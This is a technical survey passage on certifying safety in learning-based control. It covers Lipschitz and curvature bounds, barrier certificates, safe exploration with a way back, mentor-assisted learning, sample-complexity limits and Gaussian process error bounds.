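Most sensors record positions, so the learner has to estimate velocity by dividing the change in state by the time T between two measurements. A long interval blurs changes in velocity, and a short one magnifies the measurement error. If the system's speed is at most M, the error is at most

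½·L·M·T + 2σₓ/T.

This error bound is smallest at T = 2·√(σₓ/(L·M)). With L = 1 per second, M = 1 metre per second and σₓ = 1 centimetre, the best interval is 0.2 seconds and the error is at most 0.2 metres per second. Measuring ten times as often and using neighbouring readings would raise the bound to about 1 metre per second. Bajelani and colleagues derive the formula by dropping higher-order terms. But if the action and disturbance stay constant between the two readings, integrating the Lipschitz bound gives the same formula without approximation.

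More data reduce this uncertainty by shrinking the distance to the nearest observation, but the allowances for measurement error, L·σₓ and σᵥ, remain. The extra allowance for a disturbance can disappear if the disturbance is simply added to the velocity. Suppose the record contains the best action near x, taken while the disturbance helped as much as possible. Subtracting 2d from that velocity gives exactly the velocity under the worst disturbance. The method picks the most favourable observation automatically, so the learner doesn't need to identify it, but the record must contain such an observation for every state and direction.

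### Barrier functions from samples

Another way to certify a set is to find a function that the system cannot push above zero. Samari and colleagues describe *barrier certificates*, functions of the state that separate the starting states from the forbidden ones and satisfy inequalities involving the dynamics. In discrete time, let W be zero or negative inside the candidate set and positive outside it. The set is safe if it contains no forbidden state and if, for every state x in it, some action leads to a next state x' with

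W(x') ≤ γ·W(x), for some number γ ≥ 0.

If W(x) is zero or negative, so is W(x'), and the system stays in the set. Failing to find such a function doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

The learner has to verify this inequality at infinitely many states from finitely many observations. A general recipe works for any condition of the form h(z) ≤ 0. If h has Lipschitz constant L_h, then h at any point exceeds its value at the nearest sample by at most L_h times the covering radius. It is therefore enough to check the stricter condition

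h(zᵢ) ≤ −L_h × covering radius

at the samples. For example, suppose f has constant 1.2 and the learner has observed f(−2/3) = −0.6, f(0) = 0 and f(2/3) = 0.6. Every state between −1 and 1 lies within 1/3 of one of these observations, so the next state has magnitude at most 0.6 + 1.2/3 = 1. Three observations thus prove that the system never leaves this interval.

A single covering radius requires dense samples everywhere, even where the condition holds easily. Strong and colleagues avoid this by using the sampled states as corners of a *triangulation*, which divides the region into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Their W is linear on each triangle, and its slope is at most b. Let c be the largest distance between two corners, including the difference between the actions taken there. At each corner xⱼ with observed next state xⱼ', the method requires

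W(xⱼ') − γ·W(xⱼ) + b·L·c < 0.

This covers the whole triangle. Any state inside it is a weighted average of the corners, and averaging the corners' actions with the same weights gives an action for that state. This state–action pair is at most c from each corner's pair, so its next state is at most L·c from each xⱼ', and W there is at most b·L·c higher than at xⱼ'. By the corner conditions, W at the next state is below the average of the values γ·W(xⱼ) with the same weights, which equals γ·W at the original state because W is linear on the triangle.

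Because c and γ can differ between triangles, the learner needs small triangles only where the condition is nearly violated. The algorithm searches for W and γ together by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, first to find any valid function and then to enlarge the safe set. On a nonlinear two-variable system, the safe set was larger than one derived from the known equations with a simple quadratic function. On a linear system with control, it approached the largest possible safe set.

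The method can certify only sets whose boundary states move strictly inwards. The system in the section on several steps, which turns its state by 45 degrees, is safe because the state stays on a circle forever. But the state never moves inwards, so no amount of data will satisfy the condition. Standard triangulation methods also become difficult to use beyond six dimensions, although recent ones handle up to 17.

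### Growing a safe region one measurement at a time

So far the learner has worked from existing data. It can also choose its next experiment, provided the experiment is safe. The simplest case involves no dynamics, as in the controller-tuning problem from *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, where each trial starts fresh. Another example is a medical treatment whose settings must always keep the patient's comfort at or above a threshold. The learner starts with at least one setting known to be safe.

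Let q(z) be the performance at setting z, with Lipschitz constant L. The learner has measured yᵢ at zᵢ with an error of at most e. By the envelope's lower limit, the performance at a new setting z is at least

yᵢ − e − L·‖z − zᵢ‖.

The new setting is safe if this number is no lower than the threshold. This holds within a distance m/L of the measurement, where m = yᵢ − e − threshold is the safety margin. The certified region is the union of the balls with these radii around all the measurements. The same paper introduces LoSBO, an algorithm that also relies on a Lipschitz bound alone for safety.

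Suppose the true performance is q(z) = 1 − z/2, the threshold is 0 and the learner starts at z = 0. Settings above 2 are unsafe. With L = 1 and exact measurements, the margin at the start is 1, so the learner can safely move to 1. The margin there is 0.5, so it can move to 1.5, and after another trial to 1.75. Each trial halves the remaining distance to the limit. With L = 5, each trial reduces that distance by only a tenth, so covering 90 percent of the original distance takes 22 trials instead of 4.

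With exact measurements, if a path of length ℓ leads to a setting and performance stays at least m above the threshold along the whole path, about ℓ·L/m trials are enough to reach that setting. An overly large L therefore slows exploration but doesn't reduce what the learner can eventually reach.

Noise reduces what the learner can reach. A reading can be e too low, and the rule subtracts another e, so exploration may stop where performance is still 2e above the threshold. In the example with e = 0.05, this happens at 1.8. Repeating a measurement can help, because the learner can keep the highest reading.

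The learner also cannot cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region, because each certified ball contains only safe settings. To explore that region, it would need a known safe setting there to start from.

### Why a moving system needs a way back

Because a robot cannot start each trial afresh, it has to travel to each state it tests, and it must be able to do something safe afterwards. For example, a rover may be able to roll down into a valley without damage but be unable to climb back up. If every other way out is untested, the rover has to stay there or risk a route that has not been certified as safe.

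The learner therefore needs to check *returnability*. Before it enters a new state, it must have a sequence of actions that is guaranteed to bring it back to a region already known to be safe. An action is guaranteed to return the learner to that region if the action's whole envelope lies inside it.

Suppose a robot on a track has a controller that keeps it between 0 and 1, the known region, and positions above 2 are forbidden. The learner has seen the action "back" take the robot from 1 to 0.6, and L is 1.2. From 1.3, the same action leads to a position between 0.24 and 0.96, so the robot is guaranteed to return to the known region. From 1.4, it could lead to 1.08, which is outside. The limit is about 1.33, which follows from the m/L rule, where m is now 0.4, the distance between the observed landing point and the edge of the known region.

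The region can then grow. If the robot visits 1.3 and returns to 0.85, the learner gains a new observation. The known region now extends to 1.33, because the robot has a way back from every state up to that point. The new margin is 1.33 − 0.85 = 0.48, which extends the region by 0.4 beyond 1.3, to about 1.7. To move outward, the learner needs an action whose envelope also lies within the region it has certified.

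Choi and colleagues use this principle to explore in continuous time. They start with a small region and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. They use their data-driven Hamiltonian to compute the set of states from which the system can return to this region within a chosen time without entering a forbidden state. During an experiment, the learner can try any action while the system is well inside this set. It switches to the safe controller near the edge and to the backup controller in the starting region. The learner then adds the new data, recomputes the set and repeats.

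They tested the algorithm on a simulation of the XV-15, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. The state consisted of airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. The aircraft had to keep its flight path within 15 degrees of horizontal and its airspeed above a limit that depended on the tilt. The first round used 50 flights of one second each, and later rounds used 20. After 20 rounds, the certified set covered 51.6 percent of the volume of the true safe set, and no flight had broken either limit.

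The algorithm needed only about a tenth of the 43,000 recorded points for the final set, because it discarded points that the calculation never selected. Even so, each round took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor because the method evaluated nearly a million grid points. The grid would grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The test was also easier than a real flight programme because the researchers started each flight from a chosen state near the edge of the certified set. The method guarantees that the aircraft can return from such a state, but not that it can get there from hovering. The guarantee also depends on Lipschitz constants that the researchers estimated from published flight data for the same aircraft.

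### Asking for help when there is no way back

Some learners have no backup controller, and some actions cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which without trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result from experience alone.

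Their solution is a *mentor*, such as a human driver in an automated car, who can show the learner what to do in the current state. To avoid asking at every step, the learner needs a way to reuse earlier answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that knowledge carries over between similar states but becomes less reliable as the distance between them grows.

This assumption is closely related to a Lipschitz bound. Suppose each action's chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and the mentor always picks the action with the highest chance. The learner copies the action that the mentor chose in a state at distance d. Compared with that state, the copied action's chance can be up to L·d lower in the current state, and the best action's chance can be up to L·d higher. Copying therefore adds at most 2·L·d to the risk of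 catastrophe, relative to taking the best action. With L = 0.01 per metre and a distance of half a metre, the added risk is at most one percentage point.

The learner cannot use the m/L rule in this setting, because it never measures its safety margin. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that in the real world, a learner sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. The learner can still measure distances, so it asks for help when its current state is too far from any state where it has already received an answer.

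Plaut and colleagues prove that such a learner can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often. Over T steps, its expected loss of reward compared with the mentor and its expected number of questions both grow more slowly than T. Because the loss includes the long-term consequences of mistakes, an early mistake that ruins all later reward adds a loss proportional to T. The chance of such a mistake must therefore shrink towards zero as T increases.

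This guarantee is weaker than the deterministic ones above, because it concerns averages over long periods and the learner can still make a fatal mistake. It also depends on the quality of the mentor, whose errors the learner may copy. However, the learner needs no initial safe region, no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment.

The bound on the total loss also grows faster when there are more state variables. With n variables, it grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million steps is 100,000 for two variables and about 464,000 for eight.

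## Why the bounds are conservative and what reduces it

A bound is conservative when it rules out safe actions. In the quadrotor tests by Knuth and colleagues, for instance, the guaranteed error was at least 12 times the worst error that occurred. Part of such a gap comes from the Lipschitz assumption, because no tighter guarantee follows from L and the data alone. The rest comes from how the learner chose and applied L, and can be reduced.

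### The error that no method can avoid

Suppose the measurements are exact and every recorded output is zero. The function that equals L times the distance to the nearest observed input fits these data and has Lipschitz constant L, and so does its negative. At a distance r from the nearest observed input, the two functions differ by 2Lr, so any prediction there is wrong by at least Lr for one of them. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call the first function a *fooling function* because no method that uses only the data can distinguish it from its negative.

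All-zero data are the least informative case. Other outputs can narrow the envelope, as they did in the running example, but a learner cannot rely on this when planning the measurements.

Krieg and Ullrich show that any function that satisfies the assumption and passes through the data has a worst-case error at most twice the smallest possible one, so choosing a different fit can at most halve that error. Reducing it further requires more data or a stronger assumption.

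### How many observations this requires

Let the d inputs range over a cube with sides of length 1, let L = 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate (the sup-norm). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1, whatever the outputs turn out to be, requires an observation within 0.1 of every point in the cube. Each observation covers a smaller cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these fit along each axis, centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so 5ᵈ observations cover the whole cube. Fewer would not, because their smaller cubes would have too little total volume.

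The Euclidean norm requires more observations, because a ball of radius 0.1 fills only a small part of the cube around it. The last column shows the volume of the region divided by the volume of one ball, which is a lower limit on the number of observations needed.

| Inputs | Sup-norm, error 0.1 | Sup-norm, error 0.05 | Euclidean norm, error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | at least 32 |
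| 6 | 15,625 | 1 million | at least 194,000 |
| 12 | 244 million | 1 trillion | at least 750 billion |

The number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Actions count as inputs too, so a robot with eight state variables and four motors already has twelve. If 244 million measurements are needed, collecting them at one per second takes almost eight years. Doubling the Lipschitz constant L has the same effect on the number needed as halving the permitted error.

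*The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) proves that estimating even the average of a Lipschitz function over the region, rather than the whole function, can take a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. This remains true if L shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as inputs are added.

Tolerating some violations reduces the number of samples needed. Samari and colleagues give a sample size for the scenario approach, which checks a condition at random states. With ten adjustable parameters, a tolerance of 1 percent and a one-in-ten-billion chance that the guarantee fails, about 6,800 samples are enough. The formula does not directly include the number of state variables, although a system with more variables usually needs more parameters. The drawback is that the condition may fail on 1 percent of the states, and those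 could be the dangerous ones.

### An overestimated constant

The true function in the running example is 0.9x, so L = 0.9 is a valid Lipschitz bound. With this bound, the prediction between the two observations is exact, and the learner can certify that a system starting at 0.5 never enters the forbidden states above 1. With L = 1.2, which is a third larger, the learner can certify safety for only three steps.

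| Assumed L | Steps certified from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | No limit |
| 1.0 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 28 |
| 1.2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1 |

The drop is steep because L affects the result in two ways. When L is above 1, uncertainty can grow at every step. When L is above 1.1, the upper limit between the two observations, which peaks at 0.45 + L/2, also exceeds the forbidden threshold.

A small reduction in the Lipschitz constant L can tighten the bounds more than many additional observations, but the learner needs information beyond the two observations to justify it.

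### Constants that vary from place to place

A single constant has to cover the steepest point of the region, even if f is nearly flat everywhere else. One of the systems that Strong and colleagues simulated has the equations

x₁' = 0.5x₁ − 0.7x₂² and x₂' = 0.9x₂³ + x₁x₂,

with both variables between −1 and 1. The researchers used L = 4.05. Differentiating the equations gives a largest slope of about 4.03, so this constant is almost as small as it can be. But f is that steep only at two corners of the square. At the centre the slope is 0.5, an eighth of the assumed value. The published safe set took 10,201 observations, spaced 0.02 apart along each axis. The same spacing with six variables would take about a trillion.

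One remedy is to divide the region into parts and give each its own constant. Milanese and Novara suggest this but note that suitable parts may be hard to find. *Design of experiments for nonlinear system identification* (Karimshoushtari and Novara, 2020) instead gives each observation its own constant, Lᵢ, the steepest slope between that observation and any other point of the region. The envelope formula stays the same except that Lᵢ replaces L.

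Suppose f is 0 from x = 0 to x = 0.9 and then climbs steadily to 0.5 at x = 1. Its ordinary Lipschitz constant is 5, but the steepest line from the point at x = 0 to any other point on the graph has a slope of only 0.5. With this smaller slope, an observation at x = 0 limits f(0.5) to between −0.25 and 0.25, compared with −2.5 and 2.5 with the ordinary constant.

In an illustration by Karimshoushtari and Novara, the envelope becomes clearly tighter, especially where the function is flat. This requires one constant per observation, and each is as hard to establish as L. They estimate these constants from the steepest observed slopes and add an allowance for noise, so the guarantee can still fail if the function has a steep stretch that nobody has sampled.

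### Constants that vary with direction

A single constant also treats every direction alike. Karimshoushtari and Novara test their method on the system

y' = 0.88y − 0.12·tanh(15y) + 0.06u.

The next state changes by 0.06 per unit change in the action u, but by up to 0.92 per unit change in y. A single Lipschitz constant for both inputs must be at least 0.92, so the bound overstates the action's effect by a factor of at least 15.

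A learner can avoid this waste by using a separate constant Lᵢ for each input, and the saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. Take the unit cube with twelve inputs again, and suppose f changes by no more than the largest of the products Lᵢ·|zᵢ − zᵢ′|. If three inputs have a constant of 1 and the other nine have 0.2, one position along each of the nine weaker axes is enough. An error of 0.1 then requires 5³ = 125 observations instead of 244 million. Krieg and Ullrich describe a related theorem for smooth functions, in which the number of samples needed for a given root-mean-square error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs if the influence of successive inputs falls off fast enough.

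The learner now has to justify twelve constants, and a wrong one invalidates the bound just as a wrong L does. Milanese and Novara rescale the inputs and keep the Euclidean norm, which gives somewhat looser bounds than limiting each partial derivative separately. Separate limits confine the gradient to a box, but the rescaled norm allows any gradient in an ellipsoid around that box. With four inputs, even the smallest such ellipsoid has about five times the volume of the box. Milanese and Novara did not report how much rescaling alone improved their results.

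### Bounding only what a model misses

If the learner has a good model, it can apply the Lipschitz assumption to the residual, which usually changes more slowly than f. For their water heater, Milanese and Novara assumed a constant of 2.7 for the whole function and 0.07 for what remained after subtracting a small neural network. They scaled the inputs differently in the two cases, so the constants are only roughly comparable. On held-out data, the root-mean-square error of the simulated temperature was 0.96 degrees with the bound on the whole function, 0.80 with the network alone, and 0.70 with the bound on the residual.

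The improvement was much smaller for a simulated car suspension with 16 inputs, where correcting the network reduced the error from 0.66 to 0.65. All these errors are for the midpoint prediction, and the paper does not report how much narrower the envelope became.

### A limit on curvature

A Lipschitz constant L allows the slope to jump from −L to L at any point, which few physical systems do. A bound K on the second derivative rules out such jumps. Between two exact observations a distance h apart, a function of one variable can then deviate from the straight line joining them by at most K·h²/8. Halving the spacing divides this bound by four but only halves the Lipschitz bound.

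An earlier section used K = 0.6 to justify L = 1.2 in the running example. Using K directly gives a far better result. For x between 0 and 1, it implies

0.9x − 0.3x(1 − x) ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.9x + 0.3x(1 − x).

The lower limit never falls below 0 and the upper limit never exceeds 0.9, so a system that starts between 0 and 1 stays there forever. The learner lost most of its information by converting K into a Lipschitz constant, so it could certify only three steps.

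With several inputs, the benefit of bounding the second derivative depends on the accuracy required. Suppose the second derivative along each axis of the unit cube is at most 1 in magnitude, and the learner interpolates linearly along each axis between grid points. With d inputs and grid spacing h, the error is at most d·h²/8. For six inputs and an error of 0.01, the learner needs 10 points per axis, or a million observations. If it uses only a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the sup-norm, it needs 50 points per axis, or 15.6 billion observations. For an error of 0.1, the totals are 4,096 and 15,625. With twelve inputs and an error of 0.1, both methods need five points per axis.

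Assuming still more smoothness does not remove the exponential growth. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) finds that the number of observations needed still grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs when all partial derivatives up to some fixed order are at most 1. Krieg and Ullrich report that even if the derivatives of every order are at most 1, guaranteeing an error below 1 requires at least 2^(d/2) observations, where d is the number of inputs and is even. That is only 64 observations for twelve inputs, but about a million for forty.

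A curvature bound also can't be used for some systems that satisfy a Lipschitz condition. If the dynamics have a kink, such as where a motor reaches its maximum torque, no finite K bounds the curvature across it.

### Monotonicity and known physics

An engineer may know the direction of an effect but not its size, for example that opening a valve further never reduces the flow. If f never decreases, then f(x) lies between the recorded outputs on either side of x. In the running example, every state between 0 and 1 must therefore move to a state between 0 and 0.9, so the two observations are enough to prove permanent safety without a Lipschitz constant. Samari and colleagues note that for some order-preserving systems, monotonicity can reduce or remove the need for a Lipschitz constant.

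Monotonicity tightens the bounds much less outside the data. At x = 2 it implies only that f is at least 0.9 and gives no upper limit. It also helps less as input variables are added, because two observations bracket a new point only if one is lower in every coordinate and the other is higher in every coordinate. Two random points in a cube are ordered this way with probability 1/32 for six variables and 1/2,048 for twelve. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables* (Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski, 2010) proves that the number of observations required still grows exponentially with the number of variables for monotone functions, and that the same is true for convex functions.

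Knowing which variables affect which is more useful in high dimensions. Suppose there are six inputs, but each of the six next-state values depends on only two of them. On the unit cube with L = 1, each value then needs 25 observations for an error of 0.1, so 150 are enough for all six. Without knowing these dependencies, we would need 15,625. In mechanical systems, we often know part of f exactly from physics. The rate of change of a position is a velocity, which is already part of the state, so only the accelerations are unknown.

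*On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) builds such knowledge, which it calls *side information*, into an algorithm for a vehicle whose dynamics have suddenly changed, so the only relevant data come from the current trajectory. Side information can include Lipschitz bounds, local limits on the velocities, monotonicity, knowledge of which states influence each other, equations that the states must satisfy, and known terms in the dynamics. The algorithm uses these facts to narrow the range of possible velocities in the reachable-set calculation from *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data*, and extends that calculation to noisy measurements.

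Djeumou and colleagues prove that richer side information tightens the bound on how far their controller can fall short of the best one-step action. In simulations of a unicycle, a quadrotor and an aircraft, the controller reached its objective with at most a third as many interactions as the methods they compared it with. They compared whole algorithms, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from side information. They also acknowledge that their reachable sets are sometimes conservative.

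Knowing the form of f reduces the amount of data needed the most. Samari and colleagues explain that if f is linear, a single noise-free trajectory can determine it completely. A system with twelve states and actions in total needs only twelve transitions if the recorded states and actions are linearly independent. The guarantee is lost if the system is not linear.

Less rigid assumptions can also avoid exponential growth. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) studies functions of many inputs that depend only on a few linear combinations of them, and argues that functions in real problems often have extra structure. Krieg and Ullrich similarly argue in their survey that structural assumptions tend to help more than smoothness in high dimensions. A control engineer may therefore find a diagram of which variables affect which more useful than a better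 estimate of L.

### Measuring where the envelope is widest

The remedies so far strengthen the assumptions, but the learner can also choose better places to take its observations. For a learner that can test any input, Karimshoushtari and Novara propose measuring where the envelope is widest, recomputing the envelope and repeating. They prove that this reduces the largest guaranteed error to the noise bound after finitely many measurements.

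A moving system cannot jump to the most informative state, so the full algorithm has to steer it there. The algorithm picks a target state where the envelope is wide and that is close to the predicted next state. A controller then plans a route using the current envelope and updates the plan after every measurement.

The experiments compared this way of choosing the action with others in the system y' = 0.88y − 0.12·tanh(15y) + 0.06u. Each lasted 300 steps, with measurement errors of up to 0.01.

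| How the action was chosen | Largest guaranteed error | Root-mean-square prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0.568 | 0.0391 |
| Sine wave of rising frequency | 0.536 | 0.0350 |
| Random | 0.209 | 0.0214 |
| Steering to where the envelope is wide | 0.055 | 0.0062 |
| Optimised using the true system | 0.053 | 0.0061 |

Steering reduced the guaranteed error to about a quarter of that from random actions, and almost matched an experiment designed with full knowledge of the system. In another simulation, neural networks trained on data from the steered experiment had a prediction error of 0.043, against an average of 0.115 for the best standard design. The standard design covered the possible actions evenly, but it left the system near its steady states, so it missed the most nonlinear regions.

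These gains come largely from avoiding the gaps that a poor experiment leaves, so there is less to gain over an even grid, which has no such gaps. When Strong and colleagues let their algorithm choose extra samples for a linear two-variable system, it used 453 observations, while their even grid had used 441. Krieg and Ullrich write that for Lipschitz functions, choosing each point after seeing the earlier outputs does not improve the worst-case error at all. It helps only if the function's outputs are more informative than in the worst case.

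The steering algorithm also assumes that the system can travel between any two states and that every state it visits is acceptable. If some states are forbidden, the learner often cannot certify actions as safe where the envelope is widest, which is where measurements are most informative. A cautious learner therefore has to choose the most informative measurement among those it can already certify as safe, and approach the rest gradually.

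### What the caution costs

The immediate effect of a conservative bound is to rule out tasks the learner could have done. For example, Chou and colleagues' planner found no quadrotor plans when it used the largest training error as its bound. An overly large Lipschitz constant L also slows exploration in a tuning problem, and it can stop a moving system from exploring at all.

A less visible problem is that conservative bounds tempt users to lower L until the method gives a useful answer. In the running example, lowering L from 1.2 to 1.0 increases the number of certified steps from three to unlimited, and nothing in the data contradicts the change. If the physics justified a bound of 1.2 but not 1.0, the longer certificate doesn't guarantee safety.

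A Lipschitz constant can easily be set too small, as it was for a simulated mass on a spring in the paper by Milanese and Novara. The force u on the mass enters the true equation as 0.047·tanh(3u), which their linear model approximates by 0.06u. The difference has a slope of about 0.08 at u = 0, but they assumed a constant of 0.0024 for the residual, less than a thirtieth of that. The error was hard to detect from the data because this part of the residual never exceeds 0.016, and they had set the noise bound at 0.08. The resulting model did very well on their own measure, with a simulation error of 0.091 compared with 0.262 for the best neural network. The small constant did no harm to their aim of accurate simulation, but it would not give a valid guarantee to someone who reused it to keep the mass away from a wall.

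One defense of wide bounds is that they show how much the learner doesn't know. If it knows only L = 1.2 and two observations, it is right not to certify the fourth step. More measurements can narrow the bounds. In the running example, one more observation, at 0.5, was enough to certify many more steps.

This reply is right about the part of the width that follows from the assumption. But if a learner knew that the curvature was at most 0.6, or that f never decreases, and still used only L = 1.2, the extra width was avoidable, because the learner already had enough information to certify the system forever. Measuring more is also impractical when 244 million transitions are missing. With that many inputs, the engineer has to find some structure in the system, restrict it to a small region, or accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

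## What a Gaussian process assumes instead

Many control engineers bound unknown dynamics with a *Gaussian process* (GP), a probability distribution over functions, instead of a Lipschitz constant. Before seeing any data, the learner chooses a GP called the *prior*, then updates it with the observed transitions. The updated distribution, the *posterior*, gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. A function called the *kernel* links visited states to unvisited ones.

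### From a kernel to a prediction

The *kernel* k(z, z′) is the prior covariance between f(z) and f(z′). A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the *length scale*. Under this kernel, f has variance 1 everywhere. Its values at two inputs half a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.88, which falls to 0.61 at one length scale and to 0.01 at three.

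Suppose ℓ = 1, the prior mean is zero, and the learner has made one exact observation, f(1) = 0.9. At x = 0.5 the prediction is 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.47. The other observation in the running example, f(0) = 0, moves the prediction to 0.49 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.17. For any number of observations, the formulas are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

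σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(z).

Here y is the vector of observed outputs, K is the matrix of kernel values between observed inputs, k(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and those inputs, and λ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise. The function μ is the *posterior mean* and σ is the *posterior standard deviation*. If the system has several state variables, the learner can fit a separate GP to each.

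The formula for σ does not include the outputs y, as Karvonen and Oates (2026) point out in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*. At x = 0.5 the standard deviation would still be 0.17 if the second observation had been f(1) = 0. The Lipschitz envelope, in contrast, narrows when the observed outputs differ by nearly as much as L permits.

### Two meanings of the same interval

GP error bounds have the form μ(z) ± β·σ(z), where β is the *confidence multiplier*. Their meaning depends on which quantities are modeled as random, as with other probabilistic guarantees.

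On the Bayesian reading, f is a random draw from the prior. Given the data, f(z) lies within 1.96 posterior standard deviations of μ(z) with probability 95 percent at any single input z. A safety argument usually has to cover all inputs at once, which requires a larger β. Oh and colleagues set β to the expected value of the largest error over all inputs, measured in posterior standard deviations, plus √(2 ln(1/Δ)), where Δ is the permitted probability of failure. In a test on dynamics drawn from a GP, this gave β = 7.33 for Δ = 0.01, whereas about 3.0 would have been enough for a single state and action. They also estimated β from random draws of the posterior and got 5.32, but this value covers only the grid points used in the computation.

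The Bayesian probability is correct on average over systems drawn from the prior. For a particular robot, it is only as accurate as the prior's description of how such robots vary.

In the frequentist reading, f is fixed and only the measurements are random. The learner then needs a limit on f itself, usually a bound B on its *RKHS norm*. A kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, a₁k(·, z₁) + a₂k(·, z₂) + …, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is the total of aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i and j. A single squared-exponential bump of height 2 thus has norm 2, and larger or rougher functions have larger norms.

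With exact measurements, the error bound follows in one step. In this space, f(z) is the inner product of f with the kernel function centred at z. The prediction μ(z) is the inner product of f with the closest approximation to that kernel function built from those centred at the observed inputs. The approximation error has norm σ(z), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ B·σ(z).

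The multiplier is therefore B, and the bound involves no probability at all.

The two readings cannot both be true of the same system. Dette and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problem*, note that a function drawn from a GP almost surely lies outside the RKHS of the GP's kernel, so a system that satisfies the Bayesian assumption almost surely has no finite B. Both readings use the same formulas for μ and σ, but a β derived for one gives no guarantee under the other.

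### The multiplier for noisy data

Noise makes β larger. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* derives a multiplier from a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori that a learner can compute directly:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The displayed formula in that paper doubles the first logarithm, which gives a valid but looser bound. The form above matches the paper's next line and the version in Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*.

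The first term, B, covers the error that would remain with exact measurements. R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Errors that average zero and never exceed e in size satisfy this with R = e. The determinant measures how much information the observations carry. Each new observation adds ln(1 + σ²/λ) to its logarithm, where σ² is the posterior variance at that input before the observation. A measurement in an unexplored place therefore adds much more than a repeated one. δ is the probability that the bound fails at some input at some time during learning.

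In the running example, let the errors stay within 0.05, so R = 0.05, and take λ = R², B = 2 and δ = 0.01. The logarithm of the determinant is 11.5 and the last term is 9.2, so β = 2 + √20.7 = 6.55. At x = 0.5 the interval runs from −0.68 to 1.67. It includes forbidden states, whereas the Lipschitz envelope with the same noise ran from 0.25 to 0.65.

Much of this width comes from treating the noise probabilistically. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio et al., 2026) derives a tight deterministic bound for functions with a known RKHS norm bound and bounded noise. In the example, this bound limits the next state at 0.5 to between 0.15 and 0.83, which is enough to certify the step.

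Many programs skip these calculations and set β to a constant such as 2, which voids the guarantee, as Fiedler and colleagues stress.

### Lipschitz constants from the prior

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid the norm bound by taking the Bayesian reading. They assume that f is a draw from the prior and that the noise is Gaussian. Their proof lays an imaginary grid over the region so that every input is within τ of one of its M points. At a single point, the error exceeds √(2 ln(M/δ)) standard deviations with probability at most δ/M, so the chance that this happens at any grid point is at most δ. Between grid points, f, μ and σ can change only a little, which the bound covers with a small extra term:

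|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ))·σ(z) + γ.

The term γ includes τ times the Lipschitz constant of f. In the earlier sections, L multiplied the distance to the nearest observation, which the learner can reduce only by collecting data. Here it multiplies the distance to the nearest imaginary point, which can be reduced without more data. For a square with sides of 10 and δ = 0.01, shrinking τ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ raises the multiplier only from about 6.1 to 9.6, so a Lipschitz constant that is far too large does little harm.

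Lederer and colleagues also show how to get this constant from the prior. The derivative of a GP is itself a GP, so the kernel implies a limit on the slope that holds with any chosen probability. Their formula is loose. For the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 on an interval of length 10, it gives a slope limit of about 112 at 99 percent probability, although a random draw's slope stays below about 3.6 with at least that probability. In their simulation, the constant was 10 to 100 times too large. A learner could also use such a constant in a Lipschitz envelope, but there the envelope would widen in full proportion to the excess.

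### How the norm bound relates to a Lipschitz constant

A bound on the RKHS norm is also a Lipschitz bound, though in an unusual distance. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, reviews the proof, which again uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ·√(k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′)).

For the squared-exponential kernel, the square root equals √(2 − 2·exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))), where r is the ordinary distance between z and z′. Because 1 − exp(−t) never exceeds t, the square root is at most r/ℓ. A function with norm at most B therefore has a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ.

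The converse is false, because the squared-exponential RKHS contains only *analytic* functions. These have derivatives of every order, and their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. The function |x| is Lipschitz but lies outside the space because it has a kink at zero. Dynamics with a kink where a motor reaches its maximum torque are excluded for the same reason, whatever value of B is chosen.

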